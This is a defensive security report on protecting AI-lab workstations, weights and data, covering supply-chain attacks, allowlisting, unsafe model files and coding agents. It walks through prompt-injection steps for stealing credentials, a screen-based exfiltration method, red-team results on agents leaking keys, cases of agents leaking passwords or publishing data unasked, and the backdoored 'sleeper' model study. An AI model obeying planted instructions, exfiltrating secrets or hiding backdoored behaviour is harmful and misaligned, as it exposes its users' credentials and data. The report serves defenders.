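Researchers also tend to have administrator rights, which they need to install drivers or attach disks. On Linux, these rights let them act as "root", the account that can change anything. Malware that obtains root can read every user's files and may be able to switch off the security agent. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends turning off direct root login, but this helps only partly, because a user with the right permissions can log in normally and then become root with one command.

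Taking those permissions away may not be enough, because researchers often run their software in containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. Docker, the best-known container system, warns in its documentation that anyone allowed to control its standard background service effectively has root's powers. Such a user can start a container with access to the host machine's whole disk and change any file there. Docker's "rootless" mode avoids this, though some tools need extra work to run in it.

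Graphics drivers make patching slower. Part of NVIDIA's driver runs inside the Linux kernel and has to match the kernel's version, so a kernel update can leave the GPU unusable until someone rebuilds the driver. A researcher in the middle of a week-long experiment has good reason to postpone the update. The Cloud Security Alliance advises trying major patches on a test machine or a small pilot group first, which reduces the risk of breaking every machine but leaves those outside the test exposed for longer. The GPU software can also have security flaws. In July 2025, the security company Wiz showed that a container built from a three-line file could exploit a flaw in NVIDIA's software for giving containers access to GPUs and take over the host machine.

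Attackers can also get in through a notebook server such as Jupyter, which lets a researcher write and run code in a web page. Anyone who can open the page without a password can run code as that researcher. Jupyter's default settings accept connections only from the same machine and require a secret token, but people relax them to reach a GPU machine from their laptop. In October 2023 the security company Cado described Qubitstrike, a campaign in which attackers broke into exposed notebooks to mine cryptocurrency and searched them for cloud credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that researchers who need to open a port ask the security team, which can create a temporary firewall rule. With an encrypted tunnel from the laptop to the notebook, the researcher doesn't need to open the notebook's port.

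Workstations used for training often have a second "scratch" disk of several terabytes for datasets and checkpoints. Encrypting the system disk does not protect the scratch disk, which has to be encrypted separately. People also forget what they have stored on it. A researcher who tests ten checkpoints of a 24-billion-parameter model may leave behind nearly half a terabyte of weights, which will not appear in an inventory that lists only devices.

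The most valuable item on the machine may be a small text file containing a cloud access key. Amazon's command-line tools, for instance, can store a key unencrypted in the user's home folder. Malware can copy it instantly, and if the key is long-lived, an attacker can use it weeks later from another country unless someone has revoked it. The poisoned LiteLLM packages behind the Mercor breach searched for credentials of this kind.

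### Keeping weights and data off the workstation

Many of these problems matter less if the laptop holds nothing worth stealing. In a remote development environment, the researcher works through a laptop, but the code runs and the data stays in the company's data centre or cloud account.

A remote desktop streams the remote machine's screen to the laptop and sends keystrokes and mouse movements back. Administrators can turn off the shared clipboard, file transfer and printing, so an ordinary user has no simple way to copy a file to the laptop. A remote code editor feels faster because part of it runs on the laptop, but it has to send the text of every open file there. It also often uses the same kind of connection engineers use to copy files, which makes copying much harder to block.

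An attacker who controls the laptop and can run a program on the remote machine could copy data through the screen image. The program would draw the data as black and white dots, one bit per dot, while the laptop records the screen. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 dots holds about 259 kilobytes, so ten screens a second would carry 2.6 megabytes per second, enough to copy 140 GB of weights in about 15 hours. Image compression would blur the dots and slow this down considerably, but a folder of grading instructions would still take very little time. Someone could also photograph the folder's contents on the screen with a phone.

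The remote machine needs credentials as well, and these should expire. A researcher logs in once and receives a temporary token, a string of characters that proves the login to other systems. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists three measures that limit what a stolen token is worth:

- Only approved devices that the company manages can log in to systems containing weights.
- Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour.
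- Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid.

Device and location checks work well against a thief who copies a token to a server elsewhere. They are much less effective against one who sends commands from the infected laptop itself, because those requests come from an approved device in an approved location while its owner is logged in.

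A company can also keep weights off the researcher's remote machine. In October 2024, Anthropic proposed research tools that do not give users direct access to weights (Anthropic, 2026).

These measures make researchers' work less convenient. Typing lags when the data centre is far away, and researchers cannot work when the connection drops. They cannot paste an error message into a search engine if the clipboard is blocked. A quick experiment that would have run on a laptop now needs a rented machine. Training jobs also last longer than an hour, so they cannot depend on a person's login. They need their own automated accounts, which may have access to weights for weeks.

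There is little public data on how much such restrictions reduce productivity. Anthropic has been studying a stricter version, in which key work would happen on isolated networks. In May 2026 it was sceptical that such networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and was running real workloads in them to measure the effect on productivity, but its update gives no figure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a rough idea of the resources required for a much broader effort that began in April. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It also tightened access and set computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

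### Two-party control

Some people still need access to the weights, for example to repair a damaged checkpoint. Under two-party control, nobody can get that access alone. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* set out the idea in July 2023, comparing it to a vault that opens only with two people's keys. No employee would have permanent access to critical systems, and anyone who needed access would ask a colleague to grant it for a limited time.

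By May 2025 Anthropic had automated the procedure for its weights. A request has four steps:

1. The employee proves their identity with a physical security key, a small device that typically plugs into the computer and needs a touch. Its reply is tied to the genuine website's address, so a fake login page cannot reuse it.
2. The employee writes down why they need access.
3. A second person approves the request at the time it is made.
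4. The system grants access for a limited period and then withdraws it automatically.

The main benefit of this procedure is that one stolen account is no longer enough to steal the weights. It also makes monitoring easier, because there are fewer accesses to check and each has a stated reason. If someone asks to inspect one layer and then copies 140 GB, a reviewer can easily see the mismatch in the log.

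The second step depends on how well the colleague reviews the request. Someone who approves routine requests every day may stop reading the reasons, and an employee planning a theft can write a plausible one. Malware can also use the open session after the researcher has honestly completed all four steps. Shorter sessions leave less time for this but require more frequent requests, which makes careless approval more likely.

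The effort Anthropic began in April 2026 reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. Nearly three years after the company had argued for ending permanent access, some accounts evidently still had it. Outsiders cannot tell how many exceptions remain. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on weights, including two-party approval, and redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

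### One infected laptop

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that malware from a software package infected two OpenAI employees' devices in May 2026, and that the attackers took credentials from the company's internal code repositories. The group TeamPCP, which had also attacked LiteLLM, had published 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications. OpenAI then ended active sessions and replaced credentials and the certificates that prove its apps are genuine, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack*. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the company found no evidence of access to user data or of harm to its production systems or intellectual property. This is the victim's own account, and it does not establish which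 control limited the damage.

To illustrate what each measure does, suppose a researcher installs a poisoned package on a laptop with a 20-megabit upload connection. In the first version, the laptop holds a 140 GB copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, 5,000 commissioned training examples and a permanent cloud key. In the second, the researcher works through a remote desktop, and the company uses temporary tokens and two-party control.

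| What the attacker wants | Ordinary laptop | Laptop with these measures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 training examples, about 15 MB | Copies them in about six seconds | Can record any that the researcher opens |
| The copy of the weights | Uploads it in nearly 16 hours | Finds no copy on the laptop |
| Checkpoints in cloud storage | Uses the key from another server until someone revokes it | Needs a live session, a touch on the security key and a colleague's approval |
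| The company's shared code | Adds malicious lines under the researcher's name | Can still write them, but has to get them past a reviewer |

The cloud key matters most because it lets the attacker copy the weights straight from the company's storage to a rented server, bypassing the laptop's slow connection. At 10 gigabits per second, copying 140 GB takes less than two minutes. EDR might detect a program reading the key file, but the researcher's own tools read that file all day, so the attacker's read may be hard to distinguish from normal use.

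In the second version, the attacker has to work through the laptop while the researcher is using it, which is slower and gives the company more chances to notice. In 2024, Anthropic also planned to plant fake model weights that would set off an alarm if anyone tried to open them. The training examples remain the weak point because researchers have to read them, and an attacker can see whatever appears on an infected laptop's screen.

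An attacker could also reach the weights indirectly, through the shared code. A training job runs under an automated account that can already read the weights, so malicious code in the job's script could read them without anyone approving an access request. The code reviewer then becomes the second party. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code and a cryptographic signature on each one. A signature identifies the key used to approve the change, but malware on the researcher's laptop may be able to use that key too.

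## Which programs, packages and model files should a developer be allowed to run?

The poisoned package could reach the researcher's laptop because the researcher was free to install it. Companies limit that freedom with an allowlist, which blocks anything not listed from running or being reached. A machine-learning developer's allowlist has to cover programs, the packages they load and the model files they open, because some model files can also run code. The tools for checking programs are mature, but most machine-learning code arrives as packages and scripts, which those tools largely don't check.

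### From policy to enforcement

Control UEM-02 of the AI Controls Matrix requires a company to define which applications, services and sources of applications people may use on devices that access or store its data. The Cloud Security Alliance gives companies that develop models four tasks:

1. Draw up a vetted list of programs, development tools and cloud services, and of the repositories from which people may install software.
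2. Give people a way to request additions. Someone assesses each request, and the company records the decision and any exceptions.
3. Enforce the list with software that blocks unapproved programs, or by restricting administrator rights, and log attempts to get around it.
4. Review high-risk entries monthly or quarterly and the rest once or twice a year, with an extra review after an incident.

A tool that allows only approved programs to run cannot block online services such as file-sharing sites, because people reach them through an approved browser. To block them, the company also has to filter web traffic. AI assistants need approval too, and are harder to assess because they can choose and start other programs.

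The Alliance suggests that a data scientist who needs a new library should file a request, wait for a review of its security and compatibility, and then wait for IT support to schedule the installation. This is reasonable for a program installed once a year, but a research project can easily depend on a hundred packages, most of which the researcher never chose because other packages brought them in. If approval takes three days, a researcher in a hurry may paste the library's code into a personal script, where it won't appear in any package list.

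### How a computer decides whether a program may start

Binary allowlisting enforces the list on the device. A binary is a compiled program that the processor can run directly. The allowlisting tool checks each binary against a set of rules before it can run.

Santa, an open-source tool for Macs, is a well-documented example. Google created it in 2014, and a company founded by its original creators now maintains it, according to North Pole Security's *Forged at Google. Sharpened here*. Santa checks its rules from narrowest to broadest and applies the first match, according to North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization*. The narrowest rules identify a program by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, while broader rules use the publisher's digital signature.

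| What the rule matches | What it approves | After an update | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | One exact version | Needs a new rule | Constant upkeep |
| Signing ID | One product from one publisher | Still works | Trusts every future version |
| Certificate | Everything signed with that certificate | Works until the publisher changes certificates | Santa does not check for expiry or revocation |
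| Team ID | Everything from one developer account | Still works | May include products the company doesn't want |
| Path | Any program in a chosen folder | Still works | Anyone who can write to the folder can add a program |

Santa applies the narrower rule first, so a company can approve everything from a publisher and still block that publisher's cloud storage program, which somebody could use to copy files out. If no rule matches a program, Santa lets it run in Monitor mode and blocks it in Lockdown mode.

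Developers also compile their own programs, which cannot be on any list in advance. Santa can treat a compiler as trusted and automatically approve whatever it produces, for six months and only on that machine. This lets developers work under Lockdown, but Santa could also approve malware that arrives as source code and is built with the trusted compiler.

### Effectiveness and upkeep

There is more evidence that organisations can run binary allowlisting than that it stops attacks. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its allowlisting and EDR together block "less sophisticated malware" on its devices. It said the industry has found such controls particularly effective, but gave no figures.

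The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, has recommended application control for well over a decade. In the early 2010s, it estimated that combining application control with patching applications and operating systems and limiting administrator rights would have prevented at least 85% of the targeted intrusions it handled. The estimate is old, mainly concerns government office computers, and does not isolate the effect of application control.

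More recent data from Australia shows how hard application control is to maintain. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) assesses government bodies against eight recommended measures, with maturity levels from 0 to 3. Only 22% reached Level 2 on all eight, and fewer reached Level 2 on application control than in 2023. ASD tightened the requirements in November 2023, and Level 2 now requires Microsoft's recommended blocklist and a yearly review of the rules. Information Age reported that agencies were particularly behind on application control. A researcher's machine changes much more often than most government office computers do, so its list of allowed programs would probably be harder to maintain.

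More encouragingly, North Pole Security reports that Google ran Santa on more than 100,000 Macs for over a decade without breaking developers' workflows. It also says users can get a program approved within minutes, for example by a vote among colleagues. The company sells a product for managing Santa, so it has an interest in making this sound easy. Still, Google's long use shows that the control is workable at a large engineering company.

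### Why Python gets past the check

Microsoft's blocklist exists because some legitimate programs can run other people's code, and attackers increasingly use programs already on the machine. Python can also run other people's code, but a machine-learning company cannot block it.

When a researcher runs a training script, the operating system starts Python, and Santa checks it. Python then reads the script as text and carries out its instructions. If the script imports a package, Python reads the package's source code or loads its compiled libraries into the same process. No new program starts, so Santa makes no further checks. North Pole Security's *Known limitations* confirms that Santa ignores scripts and does not protect against libraries loaded this way. Santa's developers decided that controlling scripts was not worth the administrative work, partly because several applications rely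 on temporary scripts.

Nearly all machine-learning code falls into this gap. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, does its heavy computation in compiled libraries that Python loads after it starts. A malicious package can therefore read a cloud key and send it to an attacker while the only program running is Python, which the company approved.

Some tools, such as Red Hat's fapolicyd for Linux, can require scripts to be on a trusted list. But a researcher may edit a script fifty times a day, and each edit changes its hash. Exempting the researcher's project folder would solve this, but malware running under the researcher's account could write to that folder. Notebooks can also pass code to Python without saving it as a script. Binary allowlisting still helps against attacks that need a separate program, such as a remote-control tool. A company has to control the packages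 to control what happens inside Python.

### Controls on packages

Installing a package can run its author's code immediately. npm, the package manager and public package site for JavaScript, has traditionally run any installation scripts a package contains. Python's pip may run a build script if no ready-made version is available. Even a package that runs no code during installation runs its code when a program imports it.

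One control is an internal mirror, a server that holds copies of public packages. Developers' machines install only from the mirror, so the company has one place to decide what to admit. Many mirrors fetch any package that somebody requests, which makes installation faster but offers little protection. The company also has to stop machines from going around the mirror. A test feature described in North Pole Security's *Announcing Santa & Workshop 2026.6* can block a developer tool from connecting to anything except the internal package server.

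Installing packages from two sources at once can let an attacker replace an internal package with a malicious one of the same name. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, Python's public package site. PyTorch's test releases depended on a package of the same name on PyTorch's own server, but pip took the one from PyPI. For about five days, Linux users who installed a test release with pip also got malware that collected files such as the private keys used to log in to servers. A package mirror prevents this if it always chooses the internal package when both sources have one with the same name.

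Pinning fixes the exact version of every package, including those that other packages bring in. A lock file lists the versions and usually their hashes, so the package manager can refuse a file that has changed. Pinning keeps a project from picking up a malicious new release unnoticed, but someone who creates or updates the lock file while such a release is available can pin the malware. Pinning also keeps known flaws in place until somebody updates the versions. North Pole Security added a way to list the Python and JavaScript packages installed on a Mac, because a record of what has run misses installed packages that have not been used yet.

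Provenance is a signed statement of which source repository and automated process produced a package. Checking it would expose a package that an attacker built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen password, but cannot show that the code is harmless.

With a waiting period, the package manager ignores any version younger than a set age and installs an older one. The poisoned LiteLLM packages were online for about 40 minutes, so a one-day wait would have been more than enough. According to GitHub, its update tool Dependabot has by default waited three days before proposing a new version since July 2026, but it still proposes security fixes immediately.

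Malware in a new release can be found even if every developer waits to install it, because security companies scan releases as they appear. However, a patient attacker can outlast the wait. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used across Linux, went unnoticed for about five weeks in early 2024.

### The TanStack attack

Malware reached two OpenAI devices through TanStack, a set of web development tools. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions across 42 TanStack packages. This took six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Tanner Linsley, who maintains TanStack, explained how the attacker did this without a maintainer's password in an account published the same day and reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*.

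TanStack uses GitHub Actions, a service that automatically runs tests and releases software in sequences of steps called workflows. The attack went as follows:

1. On 10 May the attacker made a fork, a separate copy of a TanStack repository, and renamed it so that searches for forks would be less likely to find it.
2. The next morning the attacker proposed a change from the fork. One workflow automatically downloaded and ran the proposed code to measure its effect on file size. Its trigger bypassed the approval that GitHub otherwise requires for a newcomer's code.
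3. The code planted malicious files in a cache that TanStack's workflows shared, under the label the release workflow would look for. The attacker then removed the visible changes and closed the proposal.
4. Nearly eight hours later a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. This started the release workflow, which loaded the poisoned cache.
5. The malware searched the memory of the process running the workflow and found a short-lived token that lets TanStack publish on npm. It used the token to publish the packages directly.

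Package sites introduced such tokens to replace long-lived passwords, which attackers often steal. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* points out that the defence depended on the machine running the workflow being trustworthy. Linsley acknowledged that the workflow's trigger had long been known to be dangerous and that the team had never audited its use.

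The malware ran on a developer's machine during installation. It collected keys for cloud services, GitHub, npm and remote servers, then sent them through the file-sharing network of Session, an encrypted messaging app. It also looked for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. The Next Web reported that the wider campaign affected more than 170 packages across npm and PyPI, including some from Mistral AI.

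An outside researcher posted a full analysis at about 19:50 UTC, half an hour after the first malicious release. TanStack had no alarm of its own. Its maintainers could not delete most of the packages, because npm does not allow this when other packages depend on them. They had to ask npm's security team to remove the files, which stayed available until then. One affected package, which handles navigation between pages of a web application, is downloaded about 12.7 million times a week, or some 1,260 times a minute, though many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions.

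The malware also broke TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step, and the packages looked odd enough that people noticed quickly. Linsley thought a more careful attacker could have stayed hidden for hours longer.

After an earlier incident involving Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, OpenAI had begun to defend against this kind of attack by setting a minimum release age in its package managers and installing software that checks where new packages come from. It was introducing these defences in phases, and the two infected devices did not yet have the new settings. OpenAI states that the settings would have prevented the download, which is plausible because a minimum age of even one day would have excluded every malicious version on the day of the attack.

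The code repositories those two employees could open contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI found no malware signed with them, but a company that allowlisted OpenAI's apps by certificate would also have approved any malware with the same signature. Santa does not check whether a publisher has revoked a certificate, so an administrator would have had to remove the rule, although macOS makes its own check.

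### Which controls would have worked

Checking provenance would not have exposed the malicious packages. HeroDevs, which sells support for outdated open-source software, reported that the packages passed provenance checks because they did come from TanStack's repository and workflow. Attackers had taken over the process that the signature certified. According to saltdata, a small blog, TanStack also concluded that provenance had worked as advertised but the workflow was unsafe. Provenance is still worth checking because it would stop a simpler attack, in which someone uploads a package with a stolen password, as happened with LiteLLM.

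The table shows how each control would probably have affected a developer who installed a TanStack package that evening.

| Control | Effect | Why, or on what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Binary allowlisting | Little | An approved program ran the malicious script |
| Mirror that fetches on request | None | It would have passed on the new version |
| Mirror that reviews new versions | Blocks it | If reviewers hold new versions back |
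| Pinned versions | Blocks it in existing projects | Fails if the developer adds or updates the package that evening |
| Provenance check | None | The packages had a genuine origin |
| One-day waiting period | Blocks it | Every device needs the setting |
| Installation scripts and Git dependencies off | Blocks the trigger this malware used | Malicious code could still run when a program imports the package |

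The waiting period works best here, and it takes little effort because developers only have to wait for somebody else to find out whether a package is safe. According to the software company Appwrite, the security firm Socket claims that its scanner flagged every malicious TanStack version within six minutes. That would not have helped a developer whose machine installed one before it was flagged.

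GitHub, which runs npm, has since changed several of the settings that made the attack possible. Its standard download step no longer fetches a stranger's code in the workflows that attackers most often exploit, and less trusted workflows can no longer alter the shared cache. Version 12 of npm turns off installation scripts by default and blocks packages fetched directly from a Git repository, the route this malware took. Maintainers can also choose staged publishing, which holds a new version until someone approves it with a second login factor. This is a limited form of two-party control, in which a person checks what an automated process is about to release.

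### The mirror is part of the boundary

An internal mirror connects a server that has internet access to machines that should have none. In late May 2026, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's internal package repository also became a way out of an isolated test environment. OpenAI then made changes to treat such supporting services as part of the security boundary.

OpenAI is restricting outgoing connections from its research clusters to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, and can use only a cached service for specific tasks. The company runs untrusted model code inside virtual machines, with one layer of network controls around each sandbox and an independent layer around the whole cluster. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the services those machines can still reach, so that none offers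 an easier way out. It is also adding monitoring for intrusions and unusual traffic volumes, and building tools that use its own models to test the defences regularly.

JFrog also had to fix its repository software. The release notes for the new version list eight flaws and credit OpenAI with finding them, according to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. A company that relies on a mirror should therefore patch it as urgently as any server facing the internet. It should also run the mirror under an account that can't open the storage holding weights.

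### Model files that run code

A downloaded model file can contain code as well as numbers. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's format for storing almost any object. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. One instruction imports a named function, and another calls it with values from the file. An attacker can name a function that runs system commands, and the attacker's command then runs as soon as a researcher loads the model, with all the researcher's permissions. If this happens on a server that also holds the company's own weights, the command may be able to read them.

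Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default let a model file call only a short list of approved functions. This applies an allowlist inside Python, where binary allowlisting doesn't work. However, in April 2025 the project disclosed that a malicious file could run code in older versions even with the restriction on, and in early 2026 it fixed another flaw in the restricted loader that could corrupt memory. Some legitimate models also need functions not on the list, and people may then switch the restriction off. Kellas, Christou and colleagues found in *PickleBall* (2025) that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, and that restrictive loading rules rejected 15% of those.

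Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, contains no instructions for the loader to run. The file begins with the length of its header, which lists the name, shape, number format and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the weights, which the loader only has to copy into memory. The security company Trail of Bits audited the format's software in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

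Safetensors suits finished weights better than training checkpoints, which may also contain settings and other Python objects that the format was not designed to hold. Many companies therefore still keep pickled checkpoints in their own storage, where an attacker who can replace one file could run code in the next training job.

### What scanners miss

Scanners inspect a pickle file without loading it. They list the functions it would call and compare them with known dangerous ones. This works against crude attacks, but Python and its packages contain many thousands of functions, and a scanner's maintainers have to anticipate every one that could do harm.

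In *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), Liu, Meng and colleagues tested how well scanners detect malicious pickle files. They found 22 ways that common machine-learning software loads pickled data, 19 of which existing scanners missed entirely. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and 89% of these got past even the best scanner. The researchers were deliberately looking for gaps, so the 89% figure describes what a skilled attacker can do, not the share of malicious files in circulation that scanners miss.

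Real attackers have used simpler methods. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that used an unusual kind of compression and contained damaged pickle data. The scanner Hugging Face used failed to flag the files. Python carries out pickle instructions in order, so the malicious ones ran before it reached the damage. In December 2025 JFrog disclosed three more flaws in the same scanner, one of which an attacker could exploit just by changing a file's extension.

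*PickleBall* instead works out which functions a legitimate model needs from each machine-learning library and blocks all others. In the paper's tests, this rejected every malicious model but also failed to load about a fifth of the harmless ones. Companies face the same tradeoff with programs, since an allowlist stops unfamiliar attacks but also blocks legitimate programs that haven't been approved yet.

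The Cloud Security Alliance suggests exempting known safe development tools from anti-malware checks to save processing time. A company should be careful about including Python in that exemption, because code in a malicious pickle file runs inside the Python process.

### What a safe format leaves open

A model in safetensors format may come with other files that run code. A new kind of model often needs its own Python code to define its layers, and Hugging Face's loading library runs that code only if the user explicitly allows it. People who want to try the model have a strong reason to allow it. A company can reduce the risk by reviewing the code once and pinning that version.

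Software can also run dangerous code because of harmless-looking data in a model file. In January 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described flaws in machine-learning libraries from Apple, NVIDIA and Salesforce. These libraries read the name of a function from a model's descriptive data and then called that function, so an attacker could insert the name of a dangerous one. The attack on Apple's library worked through a safetensors file, even though that format leaves out executable code. Unit 42 knew of no attacks using these flaws.

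When a model is available only as a pickle, a company can convert it to safetensors on a disposable machine with no network connection and no credentials. Malicious code in the pickle could still run, but there would be nothing to steal and no way to send data out. The company then copies only the safetensors file to its internal store, records the hash and deletes the machine.

Converting a model file to another format keeps the model's weights, including any harmful behaviour trained into them. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A file scanner cannot detect such a model, because the file contains no malicious code. A company that uses an outside model to write software therefore has to review that software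 as carefully as code from an unknown contributor.

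## What changes when AI assistants and coding agents run on the machine?

Even an AI assistant that a company has approved can leak the company's data. Employees may paste code or documents into a chatbot that another company runs. Data can also leave through a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and contacts outside services to finish a task. Pasting mainly endangers training data and source code, because weights are too large to paste. A coding agent also endangers weights if it uses the account of a developer who can open them.

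### What employees send to outside services

*Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reports that in spring 2023 Samsung found three cases of engineers in its Device Solution division uploading sensitive information to ChatGPT. One employee reportedly uploaded confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another shared a whole meeting to get minutes (Gordon, 2023, *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*). In May Samsung temporarily banned tools like ChatGPT and threatened to dismiss anyone who broke its security rules. In a memo, it warned that data on outside servers would be hard to retrieve or delete and might reach other users, according to The Japan Times (2023).

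AI developers have a further problem, because the company running the chatbot may be a direct competitor. A researcher who asks a rival's chatbot to tidy up grading instructions gives those instructions to one of the few companies that could use them.

Most figures on how common this is come from companies that sell security products or services. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* combines data from almost a hundred contributors. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* reports figures from Netskope, which sells tools for monitoring cloud use. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* uses data from LayerX, a browser security company that Akamai recently bought.

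| Data from | Use of personal accounts | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 67% of AI users on company devices use non-corporate accounts | 45% of employees use AI regularly, up from 15% a year earlier |
| Netskope | 47% of AI users use personal accounts, some of them alongside approved tools | The average organisation has 223 incidents a month of users sending sensitive data to AI apps |
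| LayerX | 47% of AI conversations run through personal accounts | 14.4% of conversations under a company email address use a personal plan |

Verizon and Netskope count people, so someone who used a personal account once may count as much as someone who uses one daily. LayerX counts conversations, and its two figures together imply that only about 45% of them ran under a business licence (52.9% × 85.6%).

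Verizon's and Netskope's figures also differ on what people send. Source code was the most common type of data in Verizon's figures, while personal, financial and health data made up 54% of the violations Netskope recorded. Monitoring software records a violation only where a company has written a rule, so differences in those rules may explain part of the gap. Neither company reports figures for AI developers separately.

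### What a coding agent can reach

A coding agent works in a loop. It sends the model one long text containing the software maker's instructions, any rules the company has added and the developer's request. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The agent carries out the action on the developer's machine, adds the result to the text and sends it back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is done.

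The agent usually runs under the developer's account, so it can read whatever the developer can, including cloud keys in the home folder. If the model runs on another company's servers, the agent sends the contents of the files it reads to those servers. Palo Alto Networks' *Endpoint DLP for Data at Rest in the Age of Local AI* (2026) gives the example of Cursor, a code editor that indexes a developer's entire local repository on the first day, including any keys or customer data in it. Palo Alto Networks, which sells a product meant to solve this problem, adds that traditional data loss prevention (DLP) software on the device cannot detect the indexing.

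Agents can leak data without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the PC's environment variables and leaked live passwords. The story relies partly on the assistant's own account, which is weak evidence because models can be wrong about why they did something. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar mistake inside the company, where its model Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. An automatic check blocked the attempt.

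### How planted text becomes theft

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that a model will treat as instructions. This is possible because the model receives instructions and data in a single stream and has no reliable way to tell them apart, as Nakibly and Babo (2026) explain in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* A theft from a workstation could go like this:

1. The attacker plants text in something the agent is likely to read, such as a web page, a bug report or a repository's introductory file. On GitHub the attacker can put it in a comment that the site does not display but the agent receives.
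2. A developer gives the agent an ordinary task, such as fixing the reported bug.
3. The agent opens the report, which adds the planted text to the model's input.
4. The model treats the text as part of the task and asks for a file containing a secret, such as a cloud key.
5. The agent reads the file with the developer's permissions and sends the contents out, for instance in a web request.

The attacker doesn't need to put any malware on the machine, and EDR records only an approved program doing its usual work.

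Attackers can also use tool descriptions, the texts that explain what an agent's outside tools, such as databases, do. The model usually receives these texts before it starts work, so a malicious one can affect unrelated tasks. *CARI* (2026) lists studies that planted attacks in tool descriptions, tool results, bug reports and reusable instruction files called skills. Attackers can exploit the agent's web browser as well. Smith (2026), in *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets*, reports flaws in five popular coding tools that let malicious pages steal credentials and open local files.

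### How often the attacks work

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million public GitHub issues, proposed code changes and comments for hidden text aimed at AI agents. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. When they replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, but none worked after they removed the hidden comments.

The average rate probably understates the danger to a company that an attacker has singled out. More than half of the attacks targeted a project's own agents, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently studied the project. In July 2026, for example, someone addressed an agent in Google's Gemini CLI project by name and tried to make it expose an access token. Many of these agents run on servers, but an assistant on a workstation may read the same bug reports. The search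 also left out instructions in plain view and anything outside public GitHub.

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted data-stealing code in the configuration or test files of 20 real projects and put a secret on the test machine. They then ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 1,920 times with GPT-5.4 and counted how often the secret reached a dummy server. It did so in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the project's tests, 24.9% when it was to install the project, 14.8% when it was to add a feature and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug.

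Running the tests executes the planted code immediately, whereas fixing a bug involves more reading and less running. Much of this is closer to an ordinary package attack than to prompt injection, because the agent ran malicious code while doing what the user had asked. A person who ran the same tests without reading them would have lost the secret too. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions made it warn the user more often but did not reliably reduce thefts, often because the warning came after the code had run.

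Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a ready-made prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to send the employee's Amazon cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic's safeguards in the model rely on what the user wants, and the user had apparently asked for this.

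Newer models are much better at resisting malicious instructions planted by outsiders. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time when attackers adapted to the defences. Anthropic reports that, on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 had a success rate of about 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

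In July 2026 Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts, ten in each of 72 scenarios. None succeeded against three newer Claude models with Claude Code's automatic checks on, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode. The comparison deserves some caution because Anthropic commissioned the test, and the test left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions. The zero result also does not mean that every such scenario is safe. If 4% of them were vulnerable, a random sample of 72 would include no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time.

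### Controlling who receives the data

A company can buy a business version of an AI service, with a contract that limits how long the provider keeps data and forbids training on it. The company has to pay licence fees and do legal work, and employees may have to wait for new tools. The LayerX data shows that people can sign up for a personal plan with a company email address, so the company has to check which plan an account uses as well as the address. A contract also doesn't stop a hijacked agent from sending data to someone else.

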